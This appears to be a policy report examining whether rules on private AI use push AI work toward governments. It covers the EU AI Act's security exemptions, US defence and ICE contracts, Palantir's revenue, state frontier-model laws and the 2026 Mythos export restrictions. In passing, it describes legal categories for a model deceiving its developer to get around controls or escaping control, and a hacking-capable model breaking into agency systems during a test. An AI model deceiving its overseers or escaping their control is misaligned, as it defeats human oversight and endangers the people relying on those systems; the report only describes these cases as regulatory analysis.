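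The difference arose in negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Parliament wanted to require the assessment from every deployer of a high-risk system, while the Council opposed requiring it from any. In November 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a "light version" for public bodies and private providers of services of general interest. The compromise exempted most private companies, so the requirement applies more broadly to public bodies than to private companies, the reverse of a private-only rule.

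The rules for older systems are also stricter for public authorities. A private company can generally keep using a high-risk system that was on the market before the new duties began, without meeting those duties, unless the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A town hall could therefore end up with more duties than a supermarket using the same older software.

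For ordinary public services, the Act gives vendors little reason to prefer government customers. A ministry of education that uses hiring software has more obligations under the Act than a private firm that uses the same software.

### How governments won the exemption

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council's position of December 2022 widened the exemption to any activity concerning military, defence or national security matters, and dropped the word "exclusively".

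France had pressed hard for this. Maggiore and colleagues examined more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Sweden and five other countries later supported France's position.

Police lobbied too, mostly on the rules for law enforcement. Statewatch obtained a document in which an informal group of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, took credit for "important changes in the Council position" on subjects such as face recognition and the publication of police AI systems.

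Parliament refused the Council's wording, and negotiators sought a compromise until the final days. In October, Spain circulated a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which suggested a simple statement that the Act left states' responsibilities intact "in line with EU law". That would have left more room for the 2020 judgments to apply. In another note, on 24 November, the Council of the EU considered a full exemption for military and defence activities, with a separate clause protecting states' powers over "public security or national security". Including public security could have exempted much ordinary police work from the Act.

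In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published the Council's later text from the last round of talks in December. It no longer mentioned public security, and its full exemption still covered only military and defence purposes. The final Act added national security to that exemption but kept the word "exclusively". Governments therefore got more than in the December draft but less than they had asked for in 2022.

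The talks lasted more than 36 hours. ECNL, a civil society group that campaigned against the exemption, reports in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council's negotiators pressed Parliament for far-reaching concessions on security after a night without sleep. A Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues that this battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

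The exemption's defenders rely mainly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that intelligence work has its own needs and national rules, and that international law is better suited to governing lethal force. These arguments have some merit. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch law that already requires the country's intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. Applying the AI Act to these services might have changed little.

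But the argument depends on the quality of national law. The same two scholars point out that other member states have faced challenges over their intelligence services' conduct, and that the Act leaves each country with its own standards. Civil society groups also fear that governments will stretch the exemption to cover matters such as border management. The Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security to resist EU scrutiny, is a recent precedent.

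Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less hopeful because those protections usually apply after the harm has happened, and the people most affected are often the least able to complain.

### Has anything moved yet?

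The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to begin. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit and policing, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, now start on 2 August 2028.

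These duties can't have caused any shift toward government so far unless companies acted in anticipation of them. Some may have, because the original date had been public since 2024 and a company could have planned its next product around it. But the postponement should have reduced the pressure on any vendor turning to defence to avoid the high-risk duties. If that vendor's defence business kept growing just as fast, the Act was probably not the main reason.

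The bans have applied for longer, but they may have had little effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, about a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any enforcement action. Companies may have quietly dropped banned products, or they may not have worried much about getting caught.

Besliu describes European companies that work for both military and civilian customers, including Spain's Indra and the defence electronics firm Hensoldt. None of the companies in the article cites the AI Act as a reason for turning to defence. Europe's rising military budgets are a simpler explanation for such a move. Besliu worries mainly about technology moving the other way, from exempt military projects into civilian life.

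Some government use also began before the Act could have influenced it. France's constitutional court approved AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. Spain and the Netherlands were already using software to predict crime during the negotiations. Governments that wanted these tools helped bring about the exceptions by arguing for them. Heavy government use in the areas with the most exceptions would therefore not be enough to show that the exceptions caused it, because the governments would probably have bought the tools anyway.

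Companies that sold emotion recognition to employers or schools before February 2025 would make a better test than defence firms. They lost a specific market on a known date but could still sell to police, border agencies and shops. Comparing their customer lists from before and after the ban could show whether they turned to state buyers, found other private buyers or gave up the product.

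## Do defence and security contracts for AI follow civilian rules or government budgets?

Government contracts for AI seem to depend much more on budgets, wars and politics than on rules for private companies. US military contracting for AI has grown enormously even though the country has few binding AI rules for business, and Europe's defence boom began two years before the AI Act became law. The rules could still have a smaller effect that is hard to see amid that growth.

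If rules that bind only private users push AI toward the state, government contracting should grow faster in places that tighten those rules, starting around the time they take effect. The growth should be mostly in the restricted products and in companies that have lost private customers. If government demand drives the growth instead, contracts should rise after a new budget, a war or a change of government, whatever is happening in the private market.

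A third explanation is that AI got much better. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) includes a forecast that worldwide AI spending will grow 44% in 2026 alone. Governments would probably have bought more AI in these years even if their budgets and everyone's rules had stayed the same.

### What the US contract counts measure

The best-known counts come from a series of studies for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The researchers searched federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The table uses the dates and totals from the latest study, and the second-to-last column is calculated from them.

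| Period | Contracts | Money obligated | Total ceiling | Obligated as share of ceiling | Defence share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% | 76% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% | 95% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% | 98.9% |

A contract's ceiling is the most the government could pay if it placed every order and used every extension the contract allows. An agency obligates money when it legally commits to pay it, though the payment may come later. If the Pentagon signs a contract with a $200 million ceiling and places one order for $2 million, the contract adds $200 million to total ceilings and $2 million to total obligations.

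The difference between ceilings and obligations is large enough to change the conclusion. In the second batch, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) found 226 contracts with a maximum value of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. Together these account for about $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion ceiling, but agencies had obligated no money to any of them. The researchers suspected that officials had set each contract at the highest value they could sign for so that they could add money later. Over the same period, the Pentagon's obligations roughly tripled, from $190 million to $557 million according to Time magazine, while its ceilings rose sixteenfold.

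The three periods differ in length. Averaged over each period, obligations rose from about $4 million a month to $34 million and then to $240 million, so the last increase was about sevenfold, compared with nearly elevenfold in the totals. The 2024 study dates its batch differently, to the year ending in August 2023, which would make the increase about fourfold. It also reports that defence contracts rose from 254 to 657, but it found only 489 new contracts across the whole government, so at least some of its figures must include older contracts.

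A different definition of AI gives much lower growth. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a commercial market research report, put federal AI obligations at $5.6 billion over those three fiscal years, with growth of only 6%. A word search like the one for Brookings misses AI that officials describe in other terms, such as "facial recognition". It also counts old work that officials have started to call AI because the label is fashionable. Federal AI contracting has almost certainly grown since 2023, but figures like the 1,912% rise in total ceilings between the last two batches are a poor guide to how much.

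The vendors' names are more useful for testing displacement. The early contracts went mostly to small firms, many of them near military bases. Larger companies followed, including Booz Allen Hamilton, Lockheed Martin, General Atomics and Palantir, most of which had worked for government for many years. These larger companies don't seem to have turned to the state because they lost private customers to a civilian rule. Some of the smaller vendors may have, since 87% of firms in the latest batch had only one or two contracts, but confirming that would require checking their histories.

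The timing doesn't fit civilian rules well either. Contract ceilings rose almost thirteenfold in the second batch, although Congress had passed no general law restricting private use of AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers. If civilian rules were driving the contracts, growth should have slowed in 2025. The published totals can't show whether it did, because the third batch includes months under both presidents.

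### The Pentagon's deals with leading AI companies

Some of the best-known awards came after the federal rules had loosened. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Their combined ceiling of $800 million is less than 1% of the total ceiling in the third Brookings batch.

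*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers in which the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department also added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its GenAI.mil platform, which already offered Google's Gemini, at the end of August 2026.

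All four companies were free to sell to businesses and consumers throughout this period. California's SB 53 became law two months after the awards, and it regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk, not who may buy their models. So the Pentagon's purchases did not replace private sales that regulation had blocked.

Politics affected which companies got the work. As of September 2026, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The cause was a dispute over what the military could do with the models, not a change in civilian law.

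### Immigration enforcement

ICE is a useful test because its budget rose suddenly while Congress left the private market for personal data open. Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026) reports that the agency had $28.7 billion for 2025, nearly three times its 2024 budget, and at least another $56.25 billion over the following three years. ICE's large commitment to Clearview in September 2025 fits the view that contracts follow budgets.

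ICE was already a big customer, though. Techdirt, which is strongly critical of the agency, cites an estimate by Georgetown University researchers that ICE spent about $2.8 billion on surveillance, data collection and data sharing between 2008 and 2021, or around $200 million a year. Techdirt notes that the 2025 budget is ten times that $2.8 billion, but this comparison exaggerates the change because the budget also pays for officers, detention and deportations.

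Some of the agency's demand for data is long-standing, as its latest large purchase shows. In September 2026 ICE awarded a $125 million contract to Thomson Reuters Special Services, part of the information company Thomson Reuters. Wilkinson (2026) explains in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* that the service will monitor a million people and try to identify crime and fraud before they happen. ICE had asked vendors about sources such as court records, social media posts, travel data and location data. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* that the award came as ICE's investigative arm was expanding its screening and its links to biometric systems.

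This contract may not be a product of the new budget, because ICE bought a very similar service from CACI, a defence technology company, from September 2020 to March 2025. That system also had to be able to monitor a million people, and ICE obligated about $106 million for it. The new contract's headline value is only 18% higher, and ICE may not spend all of it. The two contracts may run for different lengths of time, so the annual cost could have changed more than the totals did.

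Companies also didn't need to lose private customers to become interested in these contracts. More than 50 responded when ICE asked in 2025 what the industry could offer. ICE later changed its requirements and announced that it would negotiate only with Thomson Reuters. It withdrew that plan after complaints from industry and eventually received one offer. Thomson Reuters has a large private business selling information to law firms and companies, and no civilian rule had shut that business down.

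The ICE case therefore supports the view that government demand is the main cause, but not that every purchase follows a budget increase. ICE wanted to monitor a million people long before 2025. More money probably makes it easier to keep such a system, connect it to others and buy further tools.

### Europe's defence boom

If civilian rules push AI work toward defence and security contracts, the shift should be larger in Europe than in the United States. The EU's AI Act restricts many private uses but exempts exclusively military ones, and companies have known roughly what it would require since it was first proposed in 2021.

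According to the consultancy Oxford Analytica, more than 230 defence technology start-ups have emerged in Europe since 2022, and venture capital investment in the sector reached $1.5 billion in 2025. Over 60% of the investment went to AI, surveillance, reconnaissance and advanced analytics. The largest start-up, Germany's Helsing, develops military AI and reached a valuation of €12 billion in June 2025.

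The consultancy attributes the boom to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, followed by further Russian threats and President Trump's warnings that the United States might disengage from Europe. Public funding rose most sharply after those warnings. In March 2025 the EU announced ReArm Europe, a plan to raise defence spending by about €800 billion by April 2029. Roughly €650 billion would come from national budgets, after the EU relaxed its limits on deficits, and €150 billion from EU loans for joint purchases.

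The AI Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, a month before the plan. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the plan pays for all kinds of weapons, most of which have nothing to do with the practices the Act bans.

The distribution of the loans supports the same conclusion. Poland, which borders both Ukraine and Russian territory, was allocated 29.2% of the €150 billion, the largest share of any country. We would expect this if governments were responding to a military threat. The AI Act can't explain why one member state spends much more on defence than another, because it applies across the EU. The loans cover all kinds of equipment, though, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

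Europe also remains well behind the United States in military AI despite its stricter civilian rules. Oxford Analytica cites a McKinsey estimate that European defence start-ups are about five years behind American ones, mostly because American venture capital markets are larger. Oxford Analytica attributes the American lead to close ties between technology companies and the Pentagon.

The United States had a boom in military AI without strict civilian rules, so such rules aren't necessary for one. The AI Act may still have had an effect in Europe. The war, the new budgets, the Act and rapid progress in AI all came within about four years, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. If the Act had led one in twenty of those 230 start-ups to choose defence over a civilian product, the totals would look almost the same.

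The figures aren't equivalent either, because the American ones count contracts, while the European ones are mostly investments, loans and spending targets. No European series is comparable to the Brookings counts, and a target for 2029 may never be met. The AI Act's high-risk duties also don't apply yet, so their full effect, if any, wouldn't be visible.

Britain might provide a better comparison. It faces much the same threat from Russia but is outside the AI Act, so a researcher could check whether EU companies or similar British ones were more likely to turn to defence after 2024. British companies that sell in the EU must comply with the Act, so it would be best to compare companies that sell mainly at home.

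### Palantir's two markets

Palantir, an American company whose software helps organisations combine and analyse their data, sells to both government and business. It reports these sales separately in its accounts, so readers can see whether one grows at the expense of the other.

In the third quarter of 2025, Palantir earned $486 million from the US government, 52% more than a year earlier, and $397 million from American businesses, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir US commercial revenue jumps 121% in Q3, ups outlook*. *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that a year later, US government revenue had risen 96% to $953 million and US commercial revenue had risen 148% to $984 million. This was the first time that American businesses had brought in more than the US government, whose share of Palantir's US revenue fell from 55% to 49%.

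Palantir's government revenue rose 96% while demand was growing everywhere and no rule had closed its private market. If Congress had banned a large part of the company's commercial business in late 2025, government revenue might still have risen that much, and many people would have concluded that the ban had pushed Palantir toward the state. A jump of that size would therefore be poor evidence of such a push on its own.

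They also show little sign that Palantir had to choose between its markets. In the second quarter of 2026, its US government revenue grew 90% and its US commercial revenue grew 149%, according to Fortune (2026). *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, told CNBC the business was succeeding without salespeople. If that is even roughly true, a ban on commercial sales would free few staff to pursue public contracts.

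However, Palantir is unusual because it is large and very profitable, and was already well established with government when its commercial business began to grow quickly. A start-up with ten employees and one product would find it much harder to serve both markets, so losing one could change its behaviour more. Revenue also doesn't show what customers do with the software, since a hospital scheduling nurses and an army choosing targets may pay the same amount.

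### When government work produces private products

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) found capability moving in the opposite direction, from the state to the market, in China's face recognition industry. They studied whether working for the police helps a company develop commercial products. Face recognition companies need huge numbers of pictures to train their software, and Chinese police have more of them than any private business. One contract in the study, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

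The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and found that 1,095 of them had won at least one of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They used the government's register of new software to count each firm's releases, and trained a language model to sort the products by intended customer. The model matched human judgements only about 72% of the time, so the counts are noisy.

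The study compared only firms that had won contracts from public security agencies, because the police tend to choose larger and more productive firms, which would make a comparison with firms without police contracts misleading. It compared firms whose first contract came from an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and so probably gave them access to more data, with firms whose first contract came from an area with fewer. It also adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide trends.

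The effect of the additional data is then:

effect of data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract

Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the model would otherwise predict, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products is about 20% of what the firms had released before their contracts. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government, so firms didn't increase their commercial output by doing less for the police.

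The two groups had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference. Beraja and colleagues also tested whether more money, a better reputation or closer ties to local officials explained the result for firms with data-rich contracts, and found that none did. The most likely explanation is that a firm can use the same data, or software trained on them, for both kinds of customer. For example, a program that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can be adapted to follow a shopper through a store.

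A later study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that local security agencies bought more face recognition in the three months after an episode of unrest. Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also used the weather to predict unrest, since it affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on police purchasing, and they got similar results. This is stronger causal evidence than any of the American or European figures, and it supports the view that political events drive security purchases of AI, at least in an authoritarian state.

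Firms that won contracts after unrest released about ten more products within two years, an increase of 48.6%, some of them for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Oxford Analytica warns that Europe's focus on defence could draw attention away from civilian AI, but Beraja and colleagues did not find this in China, even among firms that had won no government contracts.

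These findings complicate the displacement argument. If government work helps firms build private products, public and private use can grow together, and a rule covering only private use would interrupt the movement of capabilities from state to market rather than push them toward the state. The rule could even make government work less attractive. The 2022 study found that more firms bid for data-rich contracts, and at lower prices, presumably because they expected to profit from the data elsewhere. A firm that could no longer sell to shops would therefore have less reason to bid low for police contracts.

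Whether the same thing happens in the United States or Europe depends largely on what vendors are allowed to keep. European data protection law would make it hard for a company to train a retail product on police footage. But the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the four AI companies all contain a clause for exchanging information, including data, in both directions. If the companies can use what they learn in their commercial models, military spending could improve products that civilian rules then have to govern.

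## Who gets the most capable AI models when private release is restricted?

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to plan for catastrophic risks, but their laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity and do not stop companies from selling the models to private customers. The federal government went much further in June 2026, in the most direct test so far of who gets advanced AI when a government restricts private access. Its restrictions took two of Anthropic's models away from almost everyone, including parts of the NSA, for two weeks. Selected companies and agencies then got one model back five days before the public got the other.

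### What SB 53 requires when the customer is a federal agency

California's SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. The text in AGORA requires every such developer to publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

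Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a risk plan and follow it, summarise their risk assessments in each model report and regularly tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from their internal use of their models.

A federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would probably avoid these heavier duties, because its money comes from Congress rather than sales. This is less clear for the national laboratories that private contractors run for the Department of Energy, since a contractor has revenue.

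A developer that sells a model to a federal agency for cyber operations must publish a model report, even if the agency is the only customer, because supplying the model counts as deploying it. Providing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so officials could test an unreleased model for weeks before any report was due. The report must list the restrictions that generally apply to the model's users, but it probably doesn't have to include special terms for one agency.

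The company must also report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days of discovering them. The federal exclusion affects two of the four kinds the law defines.

| Incident | Must the company report it when a federal agency was the user? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this causes death or injury | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Not if the risk came from lawful federal activity |
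| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | Yes |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the added risk comes only from lawful federal activity |

A late amendment narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly analysis, so the company usually doesn't have to report a near miss at an agency.

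The definition of catastrophic risk is already narrow, so the exclusion removes less than it might seem to. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that escape the control of their developer or user. It also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes such as murder, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An air strike in which an officer chooses the target from a model's suggestions would probably fall outside the definition even without the exclusion.

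The exclusion matters more for autonomous operations. If a criminal gang let a model run a cyberattack by itself and the attack did $2 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it, but it would not have to report the same attack carried out lawfully by a federal agency unless someone was hurt because the model got out of control.

The company also has to be the first to decide whether the agency acted lawfully, and it may not have access to the classified facts. If it knows little about an operation, it may never discover that it had something to report.

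SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and this clause could matter more than the exclusion. If a contract barred the developer from disclosing any incident at the agency, the developer could argue that it needn't report even a theft of model weights that led to deaths. The word "strictly" suggests that a court would first look for a way to satisfy both the act and the contract, such as a report without the classified details. California already exempts these reports from its public records law, which makes that compromise easier. Even so, the clause lets an agency and a developer widen the exemption through how they word their contract.

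The exclusion also limits whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. An employee worried about a lawful federal use would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

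### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and excludes lawful federal activity in the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that rewrote the law, also defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group. The act therefore does not cover federal laboratories, whatever their income.

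The rewritten act has no exception for federal contracts. Unless the exclusion applies, a company must report a serious incident at an agency within 72 hours. A confidentiality term in its contract doesn't clearly release it from that duty. Federal secrecy laws could still prevent a full report, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It has the same exclusions as the other two laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before its final passage, also limits "person" to nongovernmental bodies, and its main provisions contain no exception for federal contracts.

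Illinois, unlike the other states, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act, and those duties use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass even if its plan ignored what federal agencies lawfully do with its model.

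None of this gives a developer much reason to turn to the government. A developer that sold only to the Pentagon would lose most of its revenue and still have to publish its plan and model reports. The state laws have the weakness Buterin described, because they don't cover a very powerful user, but they don't push models toward that user.

### Mythos before the export controls

Anthropic itself was the first to restrict its most capable model. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws, to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a wider release. It publicly named 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was among the others, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk".

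Most organisations with access used Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses. It was unclear what the NSA did with it. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that this was an authorised test of internal networks (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

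Access within the government was uneven. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in April, reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, didn't have the model. A Commerce Department centre was reportedly testing it. The administration had reduced CISA's capacity over the previous year, which may be why the agency was slower to get access.

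No law had yet closed the private market, so the NSA's use of Mythos can't count as displacement. Private companies also had the model. But because the vendor, out of caution, had limited its release, an intelligence agency was among the few users of a model the public couldn't get.

The White House then blocked Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more companies. Officials were concerned about the model's hacking abilities. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, they also believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and worried that more users would limit the government's own access.

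If that report is right, private restrictions and government use were directly connected, because each customer Anthropic turned away left more computing power for the rest. But officials seem to have restricted companies partly to protect government use, whereas the usual displacement argument is about a safety rule that increases government use by accident.

The refusal doesn't seem to have lasted. Defense One reported that Anthropic later expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of work with government and industry.

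### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to DW. The arrangement is designed to give agencies access before other users, although testing a model for a month is different from using it for intelligence work.

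Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) describes the two as essentially the same model. Fable 5 is the public version and has stronger safeguards, while Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for cybersecurity and scientific organisations.

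The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't bar American users, but the company had no quick way to separate American from foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

Accounts of the reason differ. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had warned of a way around the safeguards and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. The Washington Examiner instead cited concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

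Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

The legal basis was also new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless the user also received the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown argues that this suggests the department didn't already have the power. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

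American agencies lost access as well. One person told Defense One that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos. Another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. An official told an Economist journalist that NSA teams testing the agency's own networks had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's programme for selected organisations.

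On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and agencies qualified. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July, when Anthropic restored it worldwide.

| Period in 2026 | Selected companies and agencies | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Mythos | Fable 5, once Anthropic had launched it |
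| 12 to 26 June | Neither new model, though the NSA may have kept earlier versions | Neither new model |
| 26 June to 1 July | Mythos 5, for approved American organisations | Neither new model |
| From 1 July | Mythos 5, for a group that Anthropic was trying to expand | Fable 5 |

Agencies had one model while the public had neither, but only for five days. During the previous two weeks, the restriction had reduced government use. The NSA depended on a service that Anthropic also ran for other customers, so the agency lost access when another part of the government forced the company to withdraw the service.

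After 1 July, the public and approved organisations still had different versions. The public version had strong safeguards against hacking, while approved organisations could use one made for cybersecurity work. If hacking is the risky capability, restricting access did keep it within a selected group, but that group included private companies and, in late June, excluded allied governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original order had cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, and that all the organisations approved on 26 June were American.

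The government mainly gained control over who could use the model. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those commitments or circumstances change.

The dated letters make the cause of these changes much clearer than in the Clearview case. The letters can't show how much agencies used Mythos before and after, so nobody can calculate a leakage rate. Five days would also be too short for agencies to hire staff or start projects around a model that the public lacked.

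In the same month, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI first showed officials what the model could do, then gave it to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It called this a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks. The partners' access doesn't show that government agencies were using the model while the public waited.

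Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether agencies now get models before private customers do.

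### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic began renegotiating their contract for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both exclusions in a public statement that February. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved. He also worried that AI surveillance can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life, and that the law had not caught up. American agencies can lawfully buy a lot of personal data from private companies, so a promise to use Claude lawfully wouldn't rule out such surveillance.

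The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in building weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to letting a supplier set those limits. Congress, the courts and elected officials already set limits on the military and are accountable to the public in ways that a company isn't. A supplier might also interpret a phrase such as "mass surveillance" more broadly than the department does, perhaps during an operation. Some defence officials told Axios that the dispute proved Anthropic couldn't be trusted to be there when the military needed it, which the company denied.

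If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the exclusions might have had little practical effect. But accepting them would have conceded that suppliers can set such terms, and other suppliers might then have asked for more. Anthropic could reply that a private seller is normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms, and that the government is free to buy elsewhere.

The government bought elsewhere and also took action against Anthropic. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department also moved to make its other vendors stop using Anthropic. The label threatened business well beyond the company's own contract, and the legal powers behind the label are mainly meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

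Anthropic sued in San Francisco in March, alleging violations of free speech and due process (Security Boulevard, 2026). Courts have since split over two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

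On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The two designations rest on different laws, so the company's victory in California doesn't cancel the designation the appeals court upheld.

The majority's reasoning applies to more than Anthropic. Any company that hosts or updates its own model can influence how it behaves, whether or not the company asks for limits on military use. Unlike a tank manufacturer, an AI provider may be able to change its product's behaviour overnight, for example by changing what the model refuses to do. The government could reduce the risk of such changes by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, but it would then need the vendor's help to get improvements.

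The government's behaviour also weakened its case. In April, the NSA was using Mythos Preview and the White House was discussing wider federal use of the model, while government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked the company conceded that it was building tools that could help national security. The NSA's use of Mythos could be consistent with the lawyers' argument if the agency kept the model away from operations that a vendor could disrupt, but it hasn't explained how it used the model.

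### Who replaced Anthropic

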